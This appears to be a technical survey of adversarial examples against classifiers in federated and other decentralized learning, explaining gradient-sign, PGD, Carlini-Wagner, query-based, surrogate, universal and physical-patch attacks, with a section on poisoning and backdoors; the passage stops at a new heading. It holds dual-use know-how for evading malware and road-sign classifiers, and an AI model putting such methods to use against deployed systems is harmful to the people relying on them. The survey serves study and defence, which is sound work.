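# Adversarial Examples Against Classifiers in Decentralized AI Systems

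## Adversarial examples and decentralized AI systems

An adversarial example is an input changed within a small limit to make a classifier mislabel it, while a person would notice nothing wrong. Researchers have built such inputs for images, text, audio, video and computer-security data, according to the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

In a decentralized AI system, several parties carry out the training, the inference (the use of a trained model on new inputs), or both. Examples include phones that jointly train a keyboard model and cars that share what their sensors detect. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes jointly trained models as just as fragile against adversarial examples as models trained in one place. Decentralization also means that the attacker may be one of the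 parties.

### From input to action

A classifier assigns an input one label from a fixed list. The input is a row of numbers. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit is a row of 784 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for every label, then chooses the label with the highest score. In a neural network, the scores usually form probabilities that add up to 1. If a picture scores 0.70 for "7", 0.25 for "1" and 0.05 for all other digits together, the classifier labels it "7".

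A classifier with only two classes needs only one score. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented in 2013 and put online in 2017) describes attacks on malware detectors that compute a score g(x) for a file x. The detectors label the file legitimate if g(x) is below zero and malicious otherwise.

Then a person or system acts on the label. For example, a mail server hides a message, or a car brakes. A wrong label does not always lead to a wrong action. A car that brakes for both cyclists and pedestrians will still brake if its classifier confuses the two, but it could hit a pedestrian classified as empty road.

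The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the true label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label, so it is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Training computes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, and moves them in the opposite direction to lower the loss. An attacker can instead leave the parameters fixed, compute the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

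The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two leading scores tie; for the malware detector, it is where g(x) equals zero. To change the label, the attacker has to move the input across this boundary, and raising the loss does not always do that. If the picture of the "7" changes until "7" scores 0.50 and "1" scores 0.45, the loss almost doubles, from 0.36 to 0.69, but the label is still "7".

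### The definition

Let f be the classifier and x an input that it correctly labels y. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example for f if

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Two common norms are l∞, the largest change to any single pixel, and l2, the Euclidean length of the whole change. They can give very different values for the same change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of an image by 0.1, the l∞ size is 0.1 and the l2 size is 2.8. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

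Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", and they differ from noise in being worst-case. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, a person could hardly read them, but the classifier still got 51% right. Accuracy was zero on digits with adversarial changes, whose standard deviation was about 0.06, some sixteen times smaller.

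The norm approximates what a person would notice, and it suits images better than most other kinds of data. In the PDF files that Biggio and colleagues studied, an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, and the file must still work. In a spam email, the natural limit is the number of words the spammer can change before the message stops making sense. In such cases, a list of permitted changes replaces the inequality above, and the rest of the definition stays the same.

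*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls it a misconception that an adversarial example should change the input as little as possible. The impression comes from papers, such as that of Szegedy and colleagues, that look for the smallest change that alters the label. That smallest change measures how sensitive a model is. An attacker who can change the input by up to a fixed amount would rather use the full amount to cause a confident mistake, because an input that only just crosses the decision boundary fails as soon as the defender shifts the threshold slightly.

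### From spam filters to neural networks

Early adversarial examples targeted spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) treats filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, with a penalty for each change the adversary makes to a message. The classifier is naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each feature of the message (the logarithm of how much more likely that feature is in spam than in legitimate mail) and labels the message spam if the total passes a threshold. The adversary looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that brings the message back under the threshold. For example, if a message is over the threshold by 2.0, adding two harmless words that lower the total by 1.2 and 0.9 puts it 0.1 below the threshold, so the filter lets it through.

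Dalvi and colleagues wrote this search as an integer linear program, an optimization over yes-or-no choices. Their adversary changes an email only if the gain from fooling the filter exceeds the loss from the changes, since a spammer gains nothing from an email that no longer sells the product. This condition limits the changes, as ε does now. They also assumed that the adversary knows the filter completely. A year later, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and studied attackers who must first reverse-engineer the classifier.

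These filters were linear or close to it, and for some years researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would hold up better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a non-linear detector. According to Biggio and Roli, the strategy suited linear models but was too simple for this detector. Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, then used the gradient of the detector's score to evade both non-linear support vector machines (a standard type of classifier before deep learning) and neural networks. Fewer than ten added keywords were enough to evade a linear detector, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of PDF attacks.

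Szegedy and colleagues found the same problem in December 2013 while trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected to see the background or the shape of the object change, but the changes were almost invisible. In one set of examples, a well-known network of the time labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures, which is the source of much of the danger in decentralized systems.

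Newer papers often treat this work as the start of the subject. Biggio and Roli disagree. They have a stake in the matter, but the spam papers of 2004 support their view.

### Who holds the data, the model and the decision

"Decentralized" describes several arrangements, which give an attacker different opportunities. The table shows how roles are usually divided, using "node" to mean any participant.

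| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who holds the model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning with a server | Each client keeps its own | The server, with a copy at every client | Each client, on its own inputs |
| Peer-to-peer learning | Each node keeps its own | Each node has its own version | Each node, on its own inputs |
| Split features | Each party has different facts about the same people or objects | Each party has a part | The party that joins the parts |
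| Collaborative perception | Each vehicle has its own sensor readings and whatever others send | Each vehicle has a detector | Each vehicle, on the pooled information |
| Voting | Each voter has its own training data, or a share of a common set | Each voter has its own model | A rule applied to the votes |

Federated learning is the most studied of these. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised it for phones, which hold photos and typed text that their owners would rather not upload. A server coordinates the phones, or clients, and the data stay where they are. Their method, FedAvg, runs in rounds:

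1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data, for one or more passes.
3. Each client sends its new parameters back.
4. The server averages them, weighting each client by its number of training examples, and the result opens the next round.

Suppose two clients train a model with a single parameter that starts the round at 1.00. Client A has 600 examples, and its training moves the parameter to 0.80. Client B has 200 examples and moves it to 1.20. Weighting each client by its share of the 800 examples gives a new shared value of 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 1.20 = 0.90. A plain average would have given 1.00, the starting value. The same calculation applies to every parameter in a real model. Even the small digit-recognition networks in the original experiments had between about 200,000 and 1.7 million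 parameters.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not generally produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 600 digits. The averaged network performed poorly when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. For this reason, every training round starts from a common model, which means that all clients have similar models throughout training. When training ends, each client receives the same final model.

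Peer-to-peer learning has no central server. Each node trains on its own data, exchanges parameters with a few neighbours and averages their parameters with its own. Information takes many exchanges to cross the network, and the nodes' models differ somewhat until they converge on the same parameters. *Decentralized Federated Averaging* (2021) studies a version of FedAvg for this setting.

When features are split, each party holds different features of the same cases, and no party sees the whole input. For example, a bank may hold a customer's loan records and a shop the same customer's purchases. Each party runs its part of the model on its own features and sends the intermediate outputs to one party, usually the one that has the true labels, which computes a score from them.

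In collaborative perception, vehicles exchange raw sensor data, learned features (the intermediate numbers inside a neural network) or finished detections such as "car, 40 metres ahead". This lets a vehicle react to something its own sensors cannot detect, relying on data from another vehicle. Voting is a simpler method in which several models label the same input and a rule such as the majority picks the answer. If five models vote by majority, an attacker has to fool three of them.

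In federated and peer-to-peer learning, nodes share the training, but each node then makes decisions alone with one model. In other systems, several parties contribute to every decision by supplying different features of the input, exchanging perception messages or voting. A dishonest party in these systems can therefore interfere at inference time without changing the victim's own input.

### Data that differ from node to node

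Much of the theory of distributed training assumes that each node's data are a random sample of the whole, or "independent and identically distributed" (IID). Data on phones violate this assumption because they reflect each owner's habits. McMahan and colleagues call data non-IID when a client's own loss may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss over all clients' data.

Clients' data can differ in several ways. *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (2021) covers label skew, where clients have the classes in different proportions, and feature skew, where the same class looks different from client to client, as a handwritten "7" does from person to person. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) adds differences in how much data each client has.

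Most experiments create these conditions by dividing a standard dataset. A common split gives each client only two of the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten numerals. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) call this split pathological in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of such practices, and warn that because MNIST is easy, a method can look better on it than it would on harder images. FEMNIST contains about 805,000 handwritten letters and digits sorted by writer, so the differences between clients occur naturally. The split also affects robustness results, because it determines how far apart the clients' models drift, and an attack prepared on one client's model has to work on the others despite those differences.

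When clients' data differ greatly, a single shared model may perform poorly for all of them. Personalized federated learning gives each client a model fitted to its own data while still letting clients learn from one another. An attacker inside the federation then no longer has an exact copy of the victim's model to work from.

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes FedProx as "personalized". FedProx is a variant of FedAvg in which each client minimizes its ordinary loss plus a penalty, (μ/2)‖w − wᵗ‖², where w is the client's parameters, wᵗ is the global parameters at the start of the round, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The server in the paper's equations still averages the clients' parameters into one model. Clients differ only in the parameters they hold after local training,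 so their models are personalized only if they keep using those parameters instead of replacing them with the next average.

### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and Byzantine faults

Papers on decentralized learning use "adversarial attack" to mean different things. Xiong and colleagues use it for poisoning attacks (including backdoors), Byzantine attacks and evasion attacks. *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* uses "adversarial" only for attacks at inference time and classifies backdoors separately. When a paper claims a defence against adversarial attacks in federated learning, the reader has to check which attacks the defence covers.

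In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model that nobody has tampered with. For example, the attacker might slightly change an image of a stop sign so that a road-sign classifier labels it as something else. The altered image is an adversarial example, and this kind of attack is the main subject here.

A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data or the model updates so that the finished model misclassifies unaltered stop signs. NIST distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters, and finds model poisoning most prevalent in federated learning and supply-chain attacks. Federated learning is vulnerable because every client is allowed to send parameters to the server.

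A backdoor is a form of poisoning with a delayed effect. During training, the attacker teaches the model to react to a trigger, such as a yellow sticker. The model then labels clean stop signs correctly but labels a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign. As in evasion, the attacker alters an input at the time of use, but the sticker can be visible and works only because the model was trained beforehand to respond to it. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

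The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing and describes a participant that may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction. In federated learning it usually means a client whose updates worsen the shared model's performance, which could include a phone with faulty memory.

The distinction determines which defences are relevant. A server that discards suspicious updates can limit the damage from poisoning and Byzantine faults, but it does not stop a client that trains honestly, keeps its copy of the model and computes adversarial examples locally. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction between its own defence, which works at the test phase, and research on Sybil attacks (one attacker posing as many clients), which deals only with training.

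Xiong and colleagues consider evasion a more realistic threat than poisoning because it needs only one client. They point out that many poisoning studies let the attacker control 10 to 25% of all clients, which for a phone keyboard with billions of users would mean well over 10 million phones. This objection is fair for phones but weaker for a federation of ten hospitals, where one dishonest member is 10% of the clients.

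## How an adversarial input is computed

Most methods for computing an adversarial example either follow the gradient of the loss or estimate it. The reason this works is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the arithmetic is simple.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear two-class classifier that takes 1,000 numbers as input multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and picks the class from the score's sign. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, one input has a score of +0.2, and the attacker may change each number by at most 0.03. The attacker lowers the numbers with positive weights by 0.03 and raises those with negative weights by the same amount. Each change reduces the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003. Together, the 1,000 changes reduce it by 0.3, from +0.2 to −0.1, which flips the label.

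Each change adds only a little to the shift in the score. An attacker who could alter only ten of the numbers would shift it by 0.003. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form: changing each of n inputs by ε can shift the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with n even though the l∞ size of the change stays at ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so with weights of the same size, a change of 0.0002 to each input would shift the score by 0.3.

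Random noise changes the score much less because its effects mostly cancel. If the attacker moved each of the 1,000 numbers up or down by 0.03 at random, the score would typically shift by 0.0003 × √1000, or about 0.009, roughly a thirtieth of the worst case.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the worst-case change to images of handwritten 3s and 7s that a linear classifier had to tell apart. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an l∞ budget of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1. That is a large budget, but people can still read the altered digits because nearly every pixel in the original images is either ink or blank paper.

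Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are nearly linear because their designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. An attack that treats a network as linear should therefore work. At the same budget, such an attack raised one network's error rate on digits to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks divide their input space into a very large number of regions, and the output is exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In the paper's experiments they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in random directions. The paper concludes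 that the assumption is false.

However, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from images to their adversarial versions and found that the score of the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible because a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall, which is enough for small changes to add up.

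### Predictive but fragile features

The arithmetic explains how small changes can flip a label, but not why training gives so much weight to patterns that people do not notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training does this because these patterns predict the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With the two labels written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, so the classifier learns both robust and non-robust ones.

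To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features pointed to the labels. They started from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

1. For each training image, they picked a different class as the target.
2. They made a small adversarial change to the image so that an ordinary network assigned it to the target class.
3. They relabelled the image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
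4. They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, such a training set looks mislabelled throughout. Yet a network trained on it got 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs right when the targets were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Because a little information from the visible content can leak into the random version, a second version gave every image of a class the same wrong label. Learning from the visible content would then have lowered test accuracy, but the network still got 43.7% right.

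This is strong evidence that networks use fragile, predictive features. It does not show that every adversarial example depends on them. As a counterexample, Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that fool one network but from which another network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

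Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of features people also use, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that if they are as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them.

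This difference matters in a decentralized system because every node whose data contain a fragile feature may learn to rely on it, whereas a blind spot is specific to one set of weights.

### The attacker's goal and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "speed-limit sign" for an image of a stop sign. With only two classes, the two attacks are the same because there is only one wrong label.

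Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and how much harder depends on the target. On handwritten digits, one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a change with an average l2 size of 1.94 for the easiest wrong digit, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. A success rate for targeted attacks is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing how the targets were chosen.

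The attacker's access matters as much as the goal. This report calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's parameters. NIST also requires knowledge of the training data, and classes knowledge of the parameters without the data as one kind of grey-box access. A federated client with an exact copy of the shared model is therefore a white-box attacker in this report but a grey-box attacker under NIST's definition. The parameter-based definition is more useful for evasion, because the gradient attacks below need the parameters and never use the training data.

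| Attack | Access needed | Main cost | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign method | Model parameters | One gradient per input | A change that uses the full budget, often not the most damaging one |
| PGD | Model parameters | One gradient per step, often with several restarts | A strong change within a fixed budget |
| Carlini-Wagner | Model parameters | Thousands of gradients per input | A change close to the smallest that gives the chosen label |
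| Score queries | The model's scores for any input | Hundreds or thousands of queries per input | A change already checked on the victim's model |
| Label queries | The model's top label for any input | Usually more queries than with scores | A change already checked on the victim's model |
| Surrogate attack | A similar model | Obtaining or training that model | A change that may fail on the victim's model |
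| Universal perturbation | Some model and a sample of inputs | One long computation | A single change that works on most inputs |
| Physical patch | Usually the parameters of the victim or a surrogate | A long computation, then printing | A visible object that works from several viewpoints |

### The gradient sign method

The simplest attack takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

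Here L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, y the true label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The attacker runs the input through the model, computes the loss, and works backward through the network to find how the loss changes with each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, +1 or −1, and the attacker changes the pixel's value by ε in that direction.

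The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, because the l∞ limit gives each pixel its own allowance of ε, and using it does not reduce what is left for the others. If the loss were exactly linear, the best choice would be to use the full allowance on every pixel, even those with little effect. For the 1,000-input classifier above, the formula gives exactly the change that flipped the label. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

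*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces a widely copied illustration in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues designed the method in 2014 to be fast, partly so that they could generate adversarial examples during training. But the gradient describes the loss only near the original input, so by the time the image has moved by ε, the best direction for some pixels may have reversed.

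### Projected gradient descent

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard way of testing a model. The update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where xᵗ is the input after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π returns any input that has strayed outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. With an l∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel separately. With an l2 budget, it means shrinking the whole change until its length is ε, and the step usually follows the gradient itself instead of its sign.

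Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.04. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first two steps move the pixel to 0.54 and then 0.58. A third step would take it to 0.62, which is over the limit of 0.60, so the projection sets it to 0.60. If the gradient has reversed by the fourth step, the pixel moves back to 0.56. The gradient sign method would have moved the pixel to 0.60 in one step and left it there.

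The permitted set can depend on constraints that keep an input valid as well as on the budget, as *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) explains. For an image, every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, so a pixel that starts at 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05, however large the budget.

The loss has many peaks, so PGD may climb one that isn't the highest. The usual remedy is to start from several random points inside the budget and keep the result with the highest loss. With 20 steps from each of 10 starting points, the attack requires 200 gradient computations, compared with one for the gradient sign method.

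Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images to see how much the starting point matters. The loss peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence was experimental and came from two image datasets, and they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

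The conjecture also helps only if the gradients are informative. Some defences hide or flatten the gradient, so PGD fails even though adversarial examples exist near the original input. NIST describes attacks that defeated several such defences by substituting an approximate gradient. Evaluations therefore now often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of PGD variants and other attacks. PGD is still widely used, and newer attacks use ideas from it. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that PGD's l∞ changes often push pixels to the edge of the budget, which narrows the search for an attacker who cannot compute gradients.

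### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging change. Carlini and Wagner fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produces it. Szegedy and colleagues had set up a similar problem in 2013, but the newer version found much smaller changes. In its l2 form, it minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ),

where δ is the change, g measures how far the model is from giving the target label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The function g uses logits, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities:

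g(x′) = max(largest logit of any other class − logit of the target class, −κ).

If the target "1" has a logit of 4 and "7" has the highest logit, 6, then g is 2. It reaches zero when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, the attack then works only on making the change smaller. With κ = 3, it continues until "1" leads by 3, which requires a larger change but produces a more confident mistake.

The attack runs as follows:

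1. The attacker picks a value of c.
2. Gradient descent lowers the sum of the two terms, while a change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.
3. If the result has the target label, the attacker tries a smaller c, which puts more weight on keeping the change small. If not, the attacker tries a larger one.
4. After the last round, the attacker takes the smallest successful change and rounds each pixel to one of the 256 values that an image file can store.

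Using logits made a large difference. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives, and the best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst, cross-entropy, which was the most common objective in earlier work. They traced the problem to the final probabilities, which barely change in response to small changes in the input while the model is confident. The average gradient they measured was about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. No single value of c suits both points, whereas the logits change much more evenly between them.

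The search takes a lot of computation. When comparing objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, although 1,000 steps per value usually came within 5% of the best result. The changes they found could be very small, and in one extreme case they fooled a large image-recognition network by altering only the last bit of each pixel.

They also built versions for l∞ and for l0, which counts how many pixels change. The l∞ version penalizes only the pixels whose change exceeds a threshold. It keeps lowering the threshold until the optimization finds no solution, according to *Feature Squeezing* (2017). The l0 version repeatedly runs the l2 attack, identifies the pixels that matter least and freezes them at their original values.

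The Carlini-Wagner attack became known for defeating defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs. This defense had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of images. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* still describes it as generally more powerful than the gradient sign method, though requiring more computation. With κ = 0, however, the inputs it produces only just cross the decision boundary, so they are better suited to measuring a model's sensitivity than to a real attack.

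### Attacks that only ask questions

Many attackers can query a model but cannot see its parameters. They can still estimate the gradient if the model returns scores. The attacker raises one pixel slightly, queries the model, lowers the pixel slightly, queries again and compares the two scores. Repeating this for every pixel of a 784-pixel digit takes 1,568 queries for one gradient, and an attack needs many gradients. Practical methods therefore change many pixels at once in random patterns. NIST lists several ways to do this, including evolution strategies, which keep the variations that work, and random walks. Square Attack does not use the gradient, so it can break defences that hide the gradient, according to *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022).

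The attacker often sees only the top label. Cloud vision services and face or fingerprint recognition systems, for example, often return nothing else (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*). A small change to the input then usually leaves the output unchanged, because the label changes only at the decision boundary.

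Boundary Attack, the first method for this setting, starts with an image that has a wrong label. It moves towards the original image in small random steps and rejects any step that restores the correct label. HopSkipJumpAttack needs fewer queries because it uses the labels of points around the boundary to estimate which direction to move in.

Another group of methods searches for the direction in which the label changes at the shortest distance from the original image. To measure the distance in one direction, the attacker follows a straight line from the image until the label changes. An accurate measurement takes many queries, but a single query can show whether a new direction is better. Suppose the label changes at a distance of 5.0. The attacker tilts the line slightly and queries the point at 5.0 on the new line. If the label there is already wrong, the boundary is closer in the new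 direction. The attacker combines the results from many random tilts into a rough gradient.

Xu and colleagues added momentum to this search, so that each step also uses the directions of earlier steps. They report that their method needed fewer queries than 13 earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They improved it further by taking some trial directions from the gradients of a surrogate model.

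In a targeted attack, finding a starting direction is difficult. Yuan and colleagues limited the search to directions in which every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down. When they built such directions from random images of other classes, 21% reached the target label at some distance on CIFAR-10, but only 0.5% did so on ImageNet. Directions built from a photograph of the target class succeeded 39% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. A direction counted as successful however large the change to the image was, so these rates measure only the difficulty of finding a starting direction.

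GuidedRay, an attack by Yuan and colleagues, creates varied versions of one or more photographs of the target class and checks each resulting direction with a single query. When a direction works, the attack flips blocks of pixels between "up" and "down" and keeps each flip that shortens the distance. They report that GuidedRay had higher success rates than five other attacks at all four query limits they tested, from 500 to 5,000, including on models with adversarial training.

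Attacks that query the model now need few enough queries to be practical. NIST says recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) considers limits below 100, where an attack that starts in a poor direction has little chance of recovering. A service that keeps records could still notice a few hundred nearly identical images from one account, but an attacker with a local copy of the model leaves no such evidence.

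### Surrogate models

An attacker can avoid most or all queries to the victim by running PGD or a similar attack on a surrogate model and sending the result to the victim. NIST describes two ways to get a surrogate. The attacker can query the victim to label inputs and train a model on those labels, or can train several models without querying the victim and look for a change that fools them together.

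The attack then depends on transferability, and the attacker may not know whether it works until the input is used against the victim. Carlini and Wagner suggest setting κ above zero to find an input that the surrogate misclassifies confidently, so that the victim still misclassifies it when the two models' decision boundaries differ.

In tests by Mądry and colleagues, attacks were less effective without access to the model's parameters. Their most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attack, but 64% under attacks transferred from other models. In a decentralized system, an attacker who took part in training may already have an exact copy of the victim's model, or a surrogate very close to it.

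An attack can also combine a surrogate with queries. The version of Xu and colleagues' search that uses a surrogate's gradients still checks every step on the victim, so a poor surrogate wastes some queries without ruining the attack.

### Universal perturbations

The attacks described so far compute a new change for each input. A universal perturbation is one small change that causes errors when added to most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed how to build one from a sample of typical images. The attacker goes through the sample one image at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, the attacker finds a small extra change that makes it succeed, adds this to the perturbation and shrinks the total back to the budget. The attacker repeats this process until the perturbation fools the model on most of the sample.

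The computation takes a long time, but the attacker does it only once. After that, the attacker just adds the perturbation to each image, without needing to know in advance what the image will be, so the attack could run on a live camera feed. NIST notes that these perturbations also work across different network designs. Researchers found a similar universal method for getting malware past a commercial detector made by the security company Cylance.

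### Patches and other physical objects

An attacker usually cannot edit the pixels from a car's camera, and instead has to place something in the scene that still works when distance, angle, light and focus change. The usual method, expectation over transformation, simulates these variations during optimization. At each step, the attacker applies random rotations and changes of scale and brightness to the altered image, computes the loss for every version and follows the average gradient. Using 30 versions per step takes about 30 times as much computation as using one.

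A patch can have any colours but must stay within a small area. A 30-by-30 patch covers 1.8% of a 224-by-224 image, so its l0 size is small even though individual pixels may change completely. People can see a patch on a stop sign, but they still recognize the sign and may take the patch for graffiti. Unlike a backdoor trigger, a patch needs no earlier tampering with the model or its training data.

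NIST's taxonomy includes examples such as printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for someone else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they examine many overlapping boxes of different sizes, and the attack has to succeed in every box that contains the object. A later attack, ShapeShifter, was designed for this problem.

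### When the input is not an image

An l∞ limit assumes that each number in the input can change slightly and independently of the others, which is roughly true of sound. Carlini and Wagner slightly altered recordings so that a speech-recognition system transcribed them as any sentence they chose. In video, the attacker can spread the change over every frame or concentrate it in a few.

Text cannot be changed in such small steps. A language classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient indicates how those numbers should change, but the resulting numbers usually don't correspond to any word. The attacker therefore has to choose among real words that preserve the meaning. A 20-word message with ten acceptable substitutes per word has 11²⁰ possible versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰, so attackers tend to change one word at a time, keeping the substitution that most increases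 the classifier's error. Deciding which substitutes are acceptable is also difficult, because a synonym that works in one sentence may make no sense in another.

The numbers in a network traffic record depend on one another. Suppose a connection has 20 packets, 10,000 bytes in total and an average packet size of 500 bytes. PGD might output 21.3 packets, 9,800 bytes and an average of 530, which no real connection could produce. An attacker who adds five packets of 100 bytes changes all three numbers consistently, to 25 packets, 10,500 bytes and an average of 420. The malicious program must also still work after the change.

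NIST describes two ways of handling such dependencies. FENCE, a framework for white-box attacks, follows the gradient but updates related features together so that the record stays consistent. Sheatsley and colleagues used a program that learns the rules from data, expresses them in formal logic and moves each adversarial example to a point that satisfies them, much like the projection in PGD. Both groups found that attacks designed for images produced impossible records when used unchanged.

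After finding a consistent record, the attacker still needs a real input that produces it. For example, a malware detector may reduce an Android app to a list of features, and the attacker then needs a working app with exactly the altered features. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore searched among changes to the app itself, which guarantees that an app with the resulting features exists.

Tables of personal or financial data raise similar difficulties. A loan applicant can request a smaller amount but cannot change their age, and the debt-to-income ratio must match the debt and income listed. A single ε is also meaningless if one column is in years and another in dollars. It would be more sensible to limit changes by how difficult they are for the applicant and whether they would pass a bank clerk's checks. Dalvi and colleagues used a similar penalty for spam in 2004.

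Real attackers often skip the optimization. NIST reports a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. The sample excludes any pages that fooled the detector completely, because those would not have reached the analysts.

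## What an attacker learns by taking part in shared training

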